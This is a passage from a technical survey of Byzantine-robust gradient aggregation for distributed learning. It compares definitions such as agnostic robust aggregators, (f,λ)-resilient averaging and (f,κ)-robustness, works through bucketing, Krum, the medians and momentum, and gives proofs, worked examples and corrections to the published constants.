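Karimireddy and colleagues needed a rule that meets their definition, and in the first paper they proposed centered clipping. The server starts from a guess v of the honest average, usually the previous round's output. It shortens every difference $x_i - v$ that is longer than a radius τ to length τ, and then moves v by the average of the results:

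$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

A Byzantine vector can shift the output by at most τ/n, however far away it is. The server may repeat the step with the new v. For δ up to 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that l steps from a starting point $v_0$ give

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_l - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le (9.7\,\delta)^l\cdot 3\,\mathbb{E}\|v_0 - \bar{x}_S\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2.$$

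The first term shrinks with each step, but by only 3 percent when δ = 0.1. After enough steps, centered clipping is a robust aggregator with $\delta_{\max}$ = 0.1 and c = 4000. One step is enough if the starting guess is within about ρ of the honest average.

That constant makes the certificate very weak. An honest vector picked at random has an expected squared error of at most ρ²/2, and 4000δρ² is below this only if fewer than one worker in 8,000 is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the constants. The theorem doesn't apply to the ten-worker example, where δ is 0.2.

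A more basic difficulty is that the right radius τ depends on ρ. Suppose that in the ten-worker example four honest workers send −r and four send +r, both attackers send a very large positive number, and the server clips around v = 0 with τ = 1. For any r up to 1, the honest values cancel and each attacker contributes 1, so the output is 2/10 = 0.2. Satisfying the guarantee with this error requires c ≥ 0.05 when r = 1, c ≥ 5 when r = 0.1, and c ≥ 500 when r = 0.01. The guarantee therefore fails if the server keeps τ fixed while the honest vectors get closer together.

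The bucketing paper therefore adds a requirement to the definition. A $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-agnostic robust aggregator, or ARAgg, must satisfy the same inequality without taking ρ as an input, though it may use δ. Karimireddy and colleagues allow δ but not ρ because the Byzantine fraction stays the same during training, while the spread of the honest vectors changes from round to round. Centered clipping satisfies the inequality but isn't agnostic, and they left choosing its radius τ automatically as an open problem. In their experiments they used one simple formula for τ throughout, and it worked well. Krum and the medians never use ρ, but they violate the inequality.

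### How bucketing works

Bucketing repairs these rules by changing their inputs. The server puts the n received vectors in random order, splits the list into consecutive groups of s, called buckets, and averages the vectors in each bucket. It then passes the ⌈n/s⌉ averages to Krum or a median. If s doesn't divide n, the last bucket is smaller.

The averaging brings the honest vectors closer together. Take two clean buckets, meaning buckets without a Byzantine vector. The difference between their averages is 1/s times the sum of s differences between honest vectors. The shuffle makes these s differences uncorrelated, so their expected squared lengths add up to at most sρ². Dividing by s² leaves

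$$\mathbb{E}\|y_i - y_j\|^2 \le \frac{\rho^2}{s},$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the two bucket averages. The proof assumes full buckets, so a smaller last bucket can have a larger spread.

The drawback of bucketing is a higher fraction of bad inputs, because each Byzantine vector lands in one bucket and can completely corrupt its average. In the worst case, δn Byzantine vectors corrupt δn of the roughly n/s buckets, so the contaminated fraction rises from δ to sδ.

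Karimireddy and colleagues choose $s = \lfloor \delta_{\max}/\delta \rfloor$, the largest bucket size for which $s\delta \le \delta_{\max}$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is now the contaminated fraction that the underlying rule can tolerate. Without rounding, the squared spread of the clean buckets would fall to $\delta\rho^2/\delta_{\max}$, and rounding $s$ down increases this by at most a factor of 2. A median's error is proportional to the spread of its honest inputs, with no factor $\delta$, and bucketing introduces that factor by reducing the spread.

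With 100 workers, one attacker and $\delta_{\max}$ = 1/4, the bucket size s is 25. The rule receives four averages, three of which contain only honest vectors and are good estimates of the honest average. With no attackers, s has no upper limit, so all vectors can go into one bucket and the output is the plain mean, as the definition requires.

### The bounds for Krum and the medians

The main theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues gives the expected squared error of each rule after bucketing:

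| Rule | Requirement on $\delta_{\max}$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | below 1/4 | order δρ² |
| Geometric median | below 1/2 | order δρ² |
| Coordinate-wise median | below 1/2 | order dδρ² |

All three combinations are agnostic, because neither the shuffle nor the rule uses ρ.

The proof for the geometric median compares two points, the honest average $\bar{x}_S$ and the median y*, which lie a distance R apart. Moving from $\bar{x}_S$ to y* can reduce the distance to each contaminated bucket by at most R. By the triangle inequality, the same move increases the distance to a clean bucket $y_i$ by at least R minus twice $\|y_i - \bar{x}_S\|$. Since y* has the smallest total distance, the increases cannot exceed the reductions, and so

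$$R \le \frac{2\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}\|y_i - \bar{x}_S\|}{(\text{number of clean buckets}) - (\text{number of contaminated buckets})}.$$

The attackers' values have disappeared from the bound. Only the spread of the clean buckets and the size of their majority remain.

Let $\delta_{\max} = 1/2 - \nu$, so the contaminated fraction stays at least ν below one half. The last inequality then bounds the expected squared error by 1/ν² times the clean buckets' squared spread. That spread is δρ²/(1/2 − ν), so c = 1/(ν²(1/2 − ν)). The paper gives 1/(ν(1/2 − ν)) for the geometric median and d times that for the coordinate-wise median, so both constants are missing a factor of 1/ν. At ν = 1/4 the correct constant is 64 instead of 16. The missing factor doesn't change the order of the bound in δ and ρ.

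Krum needs a different argument because the bucket it selects depends on the data, so the bound for fixed pairs doesn't apply. The clean bucket farthest from the average can have an expected squared distance as large as the number of buckets times the typical one, so a bound based on the worst clean bucket would grow with the number of workers. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the original analysis of Krum overlooked this. However, the 2017 proof does account for the selection by summing over all honest candidates, which produces the term 2(n − f) in η².

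To avoid this growth, they compare the winner with all of its neighbors, using a version of Krum that scores each of the m buckets by its 3m/4 nearest neighbors. In the resulting inequality, each clean neighbor counts once toward limiting the winner's distance from the honest average, and each contaminated neighbor counts twice against it. With b contaminated buckets, the balance is at least 3m/4 − 3b, which is positive only if b is less than m/4. The constant is 4/(3ν(1/4 − ν)) for $\delta_{\max} = 1/4 - \nu$, and its smallest value is about 85, at $\delta_{\max}$ = 1/8. In the ten-worker example, $\delta_{\max}/\delta$ is below 1.25 because $\delta_{\max}$ is below 1/4, so s = 1 and the server runs Krum as before.

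The bound for the coordinate-wise median has a factor of d because the analysis treats each of the d coordinates as a separate problem and bounds the spread in each by the spread of the whole vector. This makes the bound useless for a network with millions of parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues suspected that the factor came from how they measured spread, since the median often did better than Krum in their experiments. Using each coordinate's own spread removes the factor, and later work proves dimension-free bounds for the median.

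### Good shuffles and bad shuffles

For the medians in the ten-worker example, $\delta_{\max}$ is below 1/2 and δ is 0.2, so s = 2. The server forms five pairs from four copies of −1 and six of +1. If every −1 is paired with a +1, four pairs average 0 and the fifth averages 1, so the median is 0 and so is the error. If each pair holds equal values, the averages are −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, and the median is 1, the same as without bucketing. If two copies of −1 are paired together and the other two are each paired with a +1, the averages are −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the median is 0.

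There are 945 ways to pair ten vectors, and in 45 of them every vector is paired with one of the same kind. The median is wrong only in those cases, which are one shuffle in 21, so the expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.048.

Copying a +1 worker is no longer the best attack, however. If both attackers send 9,999, they usually contaminate two of the five buckets, and the median becomes the largest of the three clean averages. Counting the cases shows that the output is near 1 with probability 19/35, or 54 percent, and 0 otherwise. So bucketing roughly halves the expected squared error under this attack, and the median needs c ≥ 0.68 instead of 1.25. With a contaminated fraction of 0.4, ν is 0.1 and the corrected constant is 250, so the theorem only guarantees an expected squared error of at most 200, although the actual error here never exceeds 1.

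Allouah and colleagues object that this improvement exists only on average, and that the random partition "highly compromises the worst-case robustness of the scheme". In the like-with-like shuffle, two clean buckets still lie at −1 and +1, so the spread has not fallen, while the contaminated fraction may have doubled. The same can happen for any s if the honest vectors come in groups of s identical copies and the shuffle puts each group into its own bucket. Therefore, no factor below 1 can bound the spread after bucketing for every shuffle. They add that the shuffle introduces randomness that remains even if every worker computes its exact gradient.

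The definition answers part of this objection because it bounds only the expected error, and the expectation includes random choices inside the rule. The proofs also allow contaminated buckets to hold any value, so the bound still holds if the attackers see the shuffle before they send. In the example, these attackers can choose between a huge positive and a huge negative number, which raises the expected squared error from 0.54 to about 0.70, still below 1. But the shuffle must be independent of which workers are Byzantine. The stronger attacker of Chen and colleagues, who knows the server's random bits, can choose new Byzantine workers in each round to suit the shuffle, and then the average over shuffles gives no guarantee. The objection also still applies if the guarantee must hold in every round.

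### From one round to a training run

Keeping the error small in every round doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. Attackers can send vectors that stay within the sampling noise but are always biased in the same direction, and the bias accumulates over the rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this defeats every method that uses only the current round's vectors, including all the rules described so far. For strongly convex problems, where the loss curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least μ, such a method ends with an excess loss of order δv²/μ however long it trains, where v² bounds the variance of an honest gradient. The result assumes a sufficiently large number of workers.

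Their remedy is worker momentum. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own past gradients,

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i,$$

where $g_i$ is its newest gradient and β is slightly below 1. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. Sampling noise is independent between rounds and largely cancels, whereas a consistent attack does not, so the attack becomes visible against the smaller noise. In terms of the definition, momentum lowers ρ² for the vectors that the server aggregates, and the permitted error cδρ² falls with it. This requires that the Byzantine workers remain the same throughout. If their identities can change every round, the lower bound applies to all methods, with or without memory.

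The bucketing paper extends the analysis to workers with different data. Let L be the smoothness constant of the workers' costs, Δ the initial cost minus the lowest possible one, T the number of rounds and G² the heterogeneity bound. With worker momentum and any $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-agnostic robust aggregator, the average over the rounds of the expected squared gradient norm is at most a constant times

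$$c\,\delta\,G^2 \;+\; v\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}\left(c\,\delta+\frac{1}{n}\right)} \;+\; \frac{L\Delta}{T}.$$

The last two terms vanish as T grows. If all workers hold the same data, G is zero and the gradient goes to zero even if the noise level stays fixed. Krum's (α,f) certificate, by contrast, requires the noise to vanish along with the gradient. With no attackers, the bound reduces to the standard rate for ordinary distributed training.

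The first term remains however long training runs, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on its order. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and eight of ten workers have gradient θ while the other two have gradient θ − 1. If all ten are honest, the average gradient is zero at θ = 0.2. If the last two are Byzantine workers imitating honest ones, the average honest gradient is zero at θ = 0. The server receives identical vectors in both cases, so whatever θ it returns, the average honest gradient is at least 0.1 in magnitude in one of them. The general version of this construction gives a lower bound of δG²/4 on the squared gradient.

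They get around the limit by assuming that the honest gradients differ from their average by an amount proportional to that average's length, so the disagreement disappears as training approaches a stationary point. Models with enough parameters to fit every worker's data at once behave this way. Let B² be the upper bound on the variance of the honest workers' true gradients divided by the squared length of their average. Training then provably converges to a zero gradient if B² is below 1/(60cδ). With c = 64 and one attacker among 100 workers, the honest gradients may typically differ from their average by at most 16 percent of its length. The agnostic requirement matters for this result because the rule has to adapt to the shrinking spread without taking it as an input.

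### Measuring spread by the average pair

Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, use a modified definition. They keep the bound on the error but replace the limit on every fixed pair with a limit on the average pair:

$$\frac{1}{(n-f)(n-f-1)}\sum_{i,j\in S}\mathbb{E}\|x_i - x_j\|^2 \le \rho^2.$$

For fixed vectors, the gap between the two assumptions can be large, although they describe the original as "marginally stronger". In the earlier example of seven honest workers at 0 and an eighth at 1, the largest squared distance is 1 but the average over pairs is only 0.25. As more workers are added at 0, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of honest workers. In the ten-worker example, the largest squared distance is 4 and the average is 16/7, about 2.29. With the average, the same outputs need larger constants, c ≥ 2.19 for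 Krum and the medians and c ≥ 0.243 for the trimmed mean.

The same constant c therefore gives different guarantees under the two definitions. A rule that meets the averaged version also meets the original with the same c, because the average over pairs never exceeds the maximum. The converse can fail for a rule that is sensitive to a single honest outlier.

The averaged version fits the usual assumption about data better, because the heterogeneity bound G² limits the average deviation of the workers' gradients and allows one worker to deviate far more than the rest. The convergence proof in the bucketing paper already bounds the spread for workers drawn at random, which amounts to the average pair. Gorbunov and colleagues report that Krum and both medians still qualify after bucketing. They do so because the shuffle fills clean buckets with randomly chosen honest vectors. However far apart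 the farthest honest pair is, the expected squared distance between two clean buckets is exactly the average over honest pairs divided by s, which is 8/7 in the example with s = 2.

Their training method, Byz-VR-MARINA, relies on the agnostic property in every round. With a small probability p, all honest workers compute their full gradients. Otherwise, each worker sends a compressed estimate of how its gradient has changed since the last model, and the server adds the previous aggregate to it. The spread of these vectors depends on how far the model has just moved, so it shrinks as training converges, and the server can aggregate them without an estimate of the spread. For smooth non-convex costs, the expected squared gradient after many rounds is at most 24cδG²/p. This bound is larger than the unavoidable error by a factor of order c/p and is zero when all workers hold the same data.

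For fixed vectors, the averaged measure is the honest variance in another form. Expanding the squares gives

$$\frac{1}{(n-f)(n-f-1)}\sum_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 = \frac{2(n-f)}{n-f-1}\,\Sigma_S.$$

In the ten-worker example, Σ_S is 1 and the factor is 16/7.

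## (f,λ)-resilient averaging: error measured against the widest honest gap

The (δ,c) bound holds on average over the sampling of gradients and the server's random choices, so the error in a single round can exceed it. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, define a criterion without averages. A rule F is an (f,λ)-resilient averaging rule if, for every list of n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

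$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\| \;\le\; \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

The right-hand side is λ times the honest diameter. It bounds the error itself, not its square, so λ corresponds to √(cδ) in the previous definition.

The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which n − f vectors are honest. In the ten-worker example, the server receives four copies of −1 and six of +1, and any of the 45 sets of eight could be the honest one. Fifteen of these sets average 0, 24 average 0.25 and six average 0.5. The median outputs 1, so its largest error is 1, for the sets that average 0. Those sets have a diameter of 2, which gives a ratio of 1/2. The trimmed mean outputs 1/3, and its largest ratio is 1/6. These ratios come from one input, so they are only lower bounds on λ.

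The definition involves no probability because the bound must hold for every list of input vectors, including whatever list the random sampling and the attacker produce together. One can therefore establish λ once, by studying the rule alone, and use it in any training proof.

If all vectors in S coincide, the diameter is 0 and a resilient averaging rule must output their common value. Comparative gradient elimination, which averages the n − f shortest vectors, fails this test. If eight honest workers send 1 and two Byzantine workers send 0, it keeps both zeros and outputs 0.75. The error is 0.25, but the bound is 0 for every λ. Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider centered clipping not to qualify, because its guarantee requires knowing the noise level in advance and having a good starting guess.

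The same requirement gives a lower limit on λ. Suppose eight workers send 0 and two send 1. The eight zeros could be the honest set, so the output must be 0. But six zeros and both ones could also be the honest set, with an average of 1/4 and a diameter of 1, so λ is at least 1/4. In general, no rule has a λ below f/(n − f).

### The averaging constant in decentralized learning

The honest diameter had already served as a yardstick in a setting without a server. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, study n nodes that train together by exchanging vectors over a network with unlimited message delays. They define a task called averaging agreement. Each honest node starts with a vector, and after several exchanges the honest nodes must hold nearly identical vectors.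 If $\bar{x}$ is the average of their starting vectors and $\bar{y}$ the average of their final ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar{y}-\bar{x}\|^2 \le C^2 \max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

C is the averaging constant. With a single trusted server, no agreement between servers is needed, so only this inequality remains. For a deterministic rule, it is the (f,λ) bound with λ = C.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement is equivalent to learning. Given an averaging method with constant C, they construct a training algorithm whose expected squared gradient can be made arbitrarily close to C²K², where K is the largest distance between two honest nodes' true gradients at any model. Conversely, if each node i has the cost ‖θ − x_i‖², the average cost is smallest at the honest average, so a learning algorithm also solves the averaging task. A lower bound on C therefore gives a lower bound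 on the learning error.

If each node waits for n − f vectors, no asynchronous method can have C below 2f/(n − f). In minimum-diameter averaging, each node repeatedly moves to the mean of the n − 2f received vectors with the smallest diameter. Its C comes within a factor of 3/2 of this lower bound when Byzantine nodes are a vanishing share of a large network. The method requires n ≥ 6f + 1, so ten nodes can tolerate only one attacker. A method based on the trimmed mean requires only n ≥ 3f + 1, the best possible, but its C is 4f/√(n − f). When all messages arrive on time, the lower bound on C falls to f/(n − f), the same as for λ.

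### The coefficient of each rule

Farhadkhani and colleagues derive a λ for six rules and a version of Multi-Krum, each for any f < n/2. In the table, Δ is the smaller of 2√(n − f) and √d, where d is the number of entries in a vector. "Many entries" means d ≥ 4(n − f), where Δ no longer grows with d.

| Rule | Proven λ | n = 10, f = 2, one entry | n = 10, f = 2, many entries | n = 100, f = 2, many entries |
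|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2f/(n − f) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)))·f/(n − f) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | Δf/(n − f) | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.40 |
| Mean-around-median | 2Δf/(n − f) | 0.50 | 2.83 | 0.81 |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)) | 2.03 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| Krum | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
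| Coordinate-wise median | Δn/(2(n − f)) | 0.63 | 3.54 | 10.10 |
| Limit for any rule | f/(n − f) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Minimum-diameter averaging keeps the n − f received vectors with the smallest diameter and averages them. The chosen set is the same size as S, so each contains at most f vectors that the other lacks. The two sets also share at least one vector, and the chosen set's diameter is no larger than that of S, so the distance between any vector in one and any vector in the other is at most twice the diameter of S. The two averages therefore differ by at most 2f/(n − f) times that diameter. This is within a factor of two of the limit, but with 100 workers and 20 attackers the server would have to search more than 10²⁰ sets.

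The trimmed mean exactly matches the limit when vectors have a single entry. With more entries, the proof bounds the error in each entry by the widest honest gap in that entry, and different pairs of workers can be farthest apart in different entries. If eight honest workers each send a vector with a 1 in a different entry and 0 elsewhere, the widest gap is 1 in each of the eight entries. These gaps combine to √8, although any two vectors are only √2 apart. The factor Δ accounts for this difference.

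Part of the trimmed mean's penalty is real. Suppose the vectors have 28 entries, one for each pair among the eight honest workers, and each honest worker sends 1 in the seven entries for its pairs and 0 elsewhere. If both attackers send only zeros, the trimmed mean drops the two 1s in every entry and outputs 0. The honest average is 1/4 in every entry, so the error is √28/4, about 1.32. The diameter is √12, about 3.46. The ratio of error to diameter is about 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25 but far below the proven 1.41.

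For the coordinate-wise median, the growth with n comes from the proof. Suppose that in some entry the median lies a distance e above the honest average. At least n/2 − f honest values are at or above the median, so the squared honest deviations in that entry add up to at least (n/2 − f)e². Over all entries, the squared deviations of n − f vectors total at most (n − f − 1)/2 times the squared diameter. Hence

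$$\lambda \le \sqrt{\frac{n-f-1}{n-2f}},$$

which is 1.08 for ten workers and 1.01 for a hundred, in place of 3.54 and 10.10. The table puts the median last for long vectors, but with this bound it would be ahead of Krum and the geometric median. As with the constants for (α,f)-resilience, much of the ranking reflects how tight each proof is.

### The 2022 bound for Multi-Krum

Farhadkhani and colleagues score each vector by its n − f − 1 nearest others, one more than in the original Krum, which raises the number of attackers the proof can tolerate from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2. They call the result Multi-Krum* and prove, for every m up to n − f,

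$$\lambda = \left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right)\min\left\{1,\ \frac{n-m}{n-f}\right\}.$$

The first factor bounds the distance from any selected vector to any honest one, in honest diameters. If a Byzantine vector is among the m selected, some honest vector was left out, and the Byzantine vector's score is no higher than the omitted vector's. An honest vector's score is at most n − f times the squared diameter. The Byzantine vector has at least n − 2f honest neighbors, so the nearest of them is within √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) diameters, and any other honest vector is at most one diameter farther.

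The second factor shows the benefit of averaging. At least m − f of the selected vectors are in S, and they contribute equally to both averages up to a combined weight of (m − f)/(n − f). This common part cancels, so only the remaining weight, (n − m)/(n − f), contributes to the error. For ten workers and two attackers, λ is 2.15 for m = 1 and m = 2, 1.62 for m = 4 and 0.54 for m = 8.

In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues announced the "first proof that MultiKrum is a robust aggregation rule". Their score sums over n − f neighbors, including the vector itself, as in Multi-Krum*. They also divide by n − f, which doesn't change the order of the scores, so the two rules are identical. The 2022 proposition had therefore already bounded the worst-case error of single-scoring Multi-Krum, and the claim to the first robustness proof is wrong for this version as well as for the iterated one. Bareilles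 and colleagues do not cite the 2022 paper, and they were not the first to prove that the guarantee improves with m.

Their new results are bounds measured directly against the honest variance, including lower bounds that limit how much the upper bounds could be improved. Once converted to the same scale, the 2022 bound with m = n − f is weaker than the new upper bound for 100 workers with 20 attackers, but stronger when there are only two attackers.

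### Why momentum makes the error shrink

A small λ alone doesn't make training converge. If sampling noise keeps the honest gradients apart, their diameter stays large and so does the permitted error. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore use worker momentum, as Karimireddy and colleagues do, where β is again the weight on past gradients.

The theorem for (f,λ)-resilient averaging assumes that the cost Q is smooth with constant L, that all honest workers sample from the same data, and that their gradients are unbiased with variance at most v². Unlike the (α,f) theorem, it doesn't require the noise to vanish near a stationary point.

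Let $u_i$ be the difference between worker i's momentum and the average honest momentum, and $\bar{g}$ the average honest gradient. Then

$$u_i \leftarrow \beta u_i + (1-\beta)(g_i - \bar{g}).$$

The true gradient is the same for all honest workers, so it cancels in $g_i - \bar{g}$ and leaves only noise. This noise is new in every round and independent of the old $u_i$. The expected value of $\|u_i\|^2$ is therefore multiplied by β² in each round, and the new noise adds at most 2(1 − β)²(1 + 1/(n − f))v². The two effects balance at

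$$2\,\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\left(1+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)v^2.$$

For β = 0.99 the fraction (1 − β)/(1 + β) is 1/199.

All momentums start at 0, so if the noise level is steady, their spread rises from zero to the level above during a run. Farhadkhani and colleagues' description of the momentums converging toward one another as learning proceeds is therefore not quite accurate within a run. The level is lower in longer runs, because the theorem sets β = √(1 − 24γL) with a step size γ proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The squared error of the aggregate, averaged over the rounds, is then at most 576λ²(n − f)γLv², which also shrinks like 1/√T.

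A larger β has a cost. The momentum then contains more gradients from older models, so the honest average drifts from the current true gradient. To control both effects, the proof tracks twice the cost plus 1/(8L) times the squared length of that drift. For a model drawn at random from the T models that the run visits, the expected squared gradient norm is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{v^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n-f}+\lambda^2(n-f)\right)}.$$

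This bound goes to zero for every rule with a finite λ, so λ affects only how fast it shrinks. For ten workers and two attackers, the bracketed term is about 2.1 for minimum-diameter averaging and 37.3 for Krum. Ignoring constants, the bound for Krum takes 17.5 times as many rounds to reach the same level.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that when attackers are few, minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean and mean-around-median benefit from more workers as ordinary training does, while the bounds for Krum and both medians worsen in proportion to √n. The trimmed mean benefits in this way only if the vectors have few coordinates compared with the number of workers. In a neural network, Δ is 2√(n − f), so the trimmed mean's λ²(n − f) equals 4f² regardless of the number of workers.

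Farhadkhani and colleagues tested resilient rules combined with momentum on image classification in 7,560 runs, with four attacks. In the main experiments, attackers made up five of the 15 workers for handwritten digits and five of the 25 for small color photographs. With momentum β = 0.99, the resilient rules reached about the same accuracy as training without attackers. Without momentum, an attack that shifts the honest average by one standard deviation in each entry could spoil the training. Comparative gradient elimination did badly on the photographs with and without momentum. These results support combining momentum with a resilient rule, but they show little difference between the resilient rules, whose proven values of λ differ widely.

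If the workers hold different data, their true gradients no longer cancel in $g_i - \bar{g}$, and no choice of β removes the difference between them. Farhadkhani and colleagues left this case to future work.

### One distant honest vector

The diameter depends on the two honest vectors that are farthest apart, so one unusual honest worker can loosen the bound. In the earlier example, seven honest workers send 0 and an eighth sends 1. Seven of the ten received values are 0, so the median is 0 whatever the two attackers send, and its error is 1/8. The diameter is 1, so with the proven λ of 0.625 the inequality allows an error of 0.625, five times the actual error. If there are instead 100 workers, with 20 attackers, 79 honest workers sending 0 and one sending 1, the error falls to 1/80. The diameter and λ are unchanged, so the bound is 50 times the error.

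A smaller λ cannot fix this, because the same λ must also cover inputs such as 49 honest workers at 0 and 31 at 1. If the 20 attackers send 1, the median is 1, the honest average is 0.39 and the error is 0.61 diameters.

Distant vectors also weaken the training theorem. Even when the noise variance is bounded, any honest worker can occasionally land far from the others. To bound the expected squared diameter, Farhadkhani and colleagues replace the largest squared deviation with the sum over all honest workers, which introduces the factor n − f beside λ². If the deviations all have similar lengths, the sum is about n − f times the largest one. The honest variance doesn't need this step because it averages the squared deviations. It also differs between the two inputs with 100 workers, at about 0.01 for the lone outlier and 0.24 for the split of 49 and 31.

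## (f,κ)-robustness: error measured against honest variance

A lone honest outlier and an even split between two values can have the same diameter, so a bound based on the diameter is loose for at least one of them. Allouah and colleagues therefore use the honest variance instead. For f < n/2, they call a rule F (f,κ)-robust if, for every list of n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\,\Sigma_S \;=\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2.$$

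Like the (f,λ) bound, this one involves no probability and must hold for every S.

In the ten-worker example, the median outputs 1. If the honest workers average 0, their variance is 1, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 1. The ratio is 0.6 if they average 0.25 and 1/3 if they average 0.5. Any κ for the median must therefore be at least 1. The trimmed mean outputs 1/3, and its largest ratio on this input is 1/9.

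### Variance compared with diameter

The two earlier inputs with 100 workers and 20 attackers show the difference for the median. When the honest workers split 49 to 31, the error is 0.61 and the variance is 0.237, so λ must be at least 0.61 and κ at least 1.58.

For the lone outlier among 80 honest workers, the median's error is 0.0125. With λ = 0.61, the diameter bound allows an error of 0.61, which is 49 times the actual error. With κ = 1.58, the variance bound allows √(1.58 × 0.0123) ≈ 0.14, which is 11 times the actual error. The variance bound is still loose, but it shrinks as more honest workers join at 0, while the diameter bound does not change.

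The earlier formula for the average honest pair implies that the honest variance is at most half the squared diameter. An (f,κ)-robust rule is therefore an (f,λ)-resilient averaging rule with λ = √(κ/2), as Allouah and colleagues prove. In the other direction, the squared diameter can be as large as about 2(n − f) times the variance, so an (f,λ)-resilient averaging rule is only guaranteed to be (f,κ)-robust with κ = 2(n − f)λ². Converting κ to λ and back therefore multiplies it by n − f, which is 80 in this example.

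Variance also works better than diameter for long vectors. Squared errors and variances both add up over a vector's entries, so Allouah and colleagues can prove that a coordinate-wise rule with coefficient κ on single numbers has the same κ on vectors of any length. Diameters don't add up this way, so in the earlier example the trimmed mean's ratio of error to diameter rose from 0.25 for one entry to 0.38 for all 28. Its ratio of squared error to variance is 1/3 in both cases.

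### The universal lower bound

That value of 1/3 is the smallest κ any rule can have for ten workers and two attackers. The proof uses the input that gave the limit on λ, with n − f vectors at 0 and f vectors at 1.

As before, F must output 0, because the zeros could be the honest set and their variance is 0. If the honest set instead consists of the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros, its average is f/(n − f) and its variance is

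$$\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}.$$

The output is still 0, so the squared error is f²/(n − f)². Dividing by the variance gives

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

If 2f ≥ n, there are enough ones to fill the second honest set. Its variance is then 0 too, and F would have to output both 0 and 1. So no rule is (f,κ)-robust for any κ unless n > 2f.

For ten workers, the bound f/(n − 2f) is 1/8 with one attacker, 1/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 2 with four. It grows without limit as the number of attackers approaches half of a large group, whereas the corresponding bound on λ, f/(n − f), stays below 1. As long as the Byzantine fraction stays a fixed distance below one half, f/(n − 2f) is within a constant factor of f/n, so a rule with κ of order f/n is order-optimal.

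### From κ to a guarantee for gradient descent

Allouah and colleagues first analyze training without sampling noise, in which every honest worker computes its gradient on all of its data. Let Q be the average cost of the honest workers, with smoothness constant L and lowest value Q*. In round t the server aggregates the gradients at the model θ_{t−1} into R_t and sets θ_t = θ_{t−1} − R_t/L. After T rounds, it returns the model θ̂ whose aggregate was shortest, since it cannot observe the true gradient. If F is (f,κ)-robust and G² bounds the heterogeneity, the theorem states that

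$$\|\nabla Q(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(Q(\theta_0)-Q^*)}{T}.$$

The proof starts from the smoothness inequality for one step of size 1/L:

$$Q(\theta_t)-Q(\theta_{t-1}) \;\le\; -\frac1L\langle\nabla Q(\theta_{t-1}),R_t\rangle+\frac{1}{2L}\|R_t\|^2 .$$

The right-hand side equals 1/(2L) times $\|R_t-\nabla Q(\theta_{t-1})\|^2-\|\nabla Q(\theta_{t-1})\|^2$. Rearranging gives

$$\|\nabla Q(\theta_{t-1})\|^2 \;\le\; \|R_t-\nabla Q(\theta_{t-1})\|^2+2L\,\bigl(Q(\theta_{t-1})-Q(\theta_t)\bigr).$$

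The first term on the right is the squared aggregation error. By the definition it is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, which is at most κG². The definition and the heterogeneity assumption use the same measure of spread, so nothing is lost here. With the diameter, the same step would cost a factor of order n − f. The second term telescopes: when the proof averages over all rounds, only the first and last costs remain, and

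$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla Q(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2+\frac{2L\,(Q(\theta_0)-Q^*)}{T}.$$

The final step of the proof, from this average to the returned model, contains a mistake. It sets the length of the true gradient at θ̂ equal to the length of the shortest aggregate, but the two can differ by up to √κ·G. Correcting this changes 4κG² to 10κG² and leaves the other term unchanged. Returning one of the T models at random avoids the problem, because the expected squared length of the gradient is then exactly the average above.

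### Why κ of order f/n is enough

The term κG² does not shrink with more rounds, and the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues already showed that some such term is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues adapt that argument so that both of its indistinguishable cases have n − f honest workers, which turns the two-set argument for κ into a training problem. They give n − f workers the cost ‖θ‖²/2 and the other f the cost ‖θ − z‖²/2. The average honest gradient is zero at θ = 0 if the Byzantine workers are those with z, and at fz/(n − f) if they are among the rest. Its length at any other model is the distance to that point, and every model is at least half the gap away from one of the two points. In terms of G², this means that in one of the cases

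$$\|\nabla Q(\hat\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2 .$$

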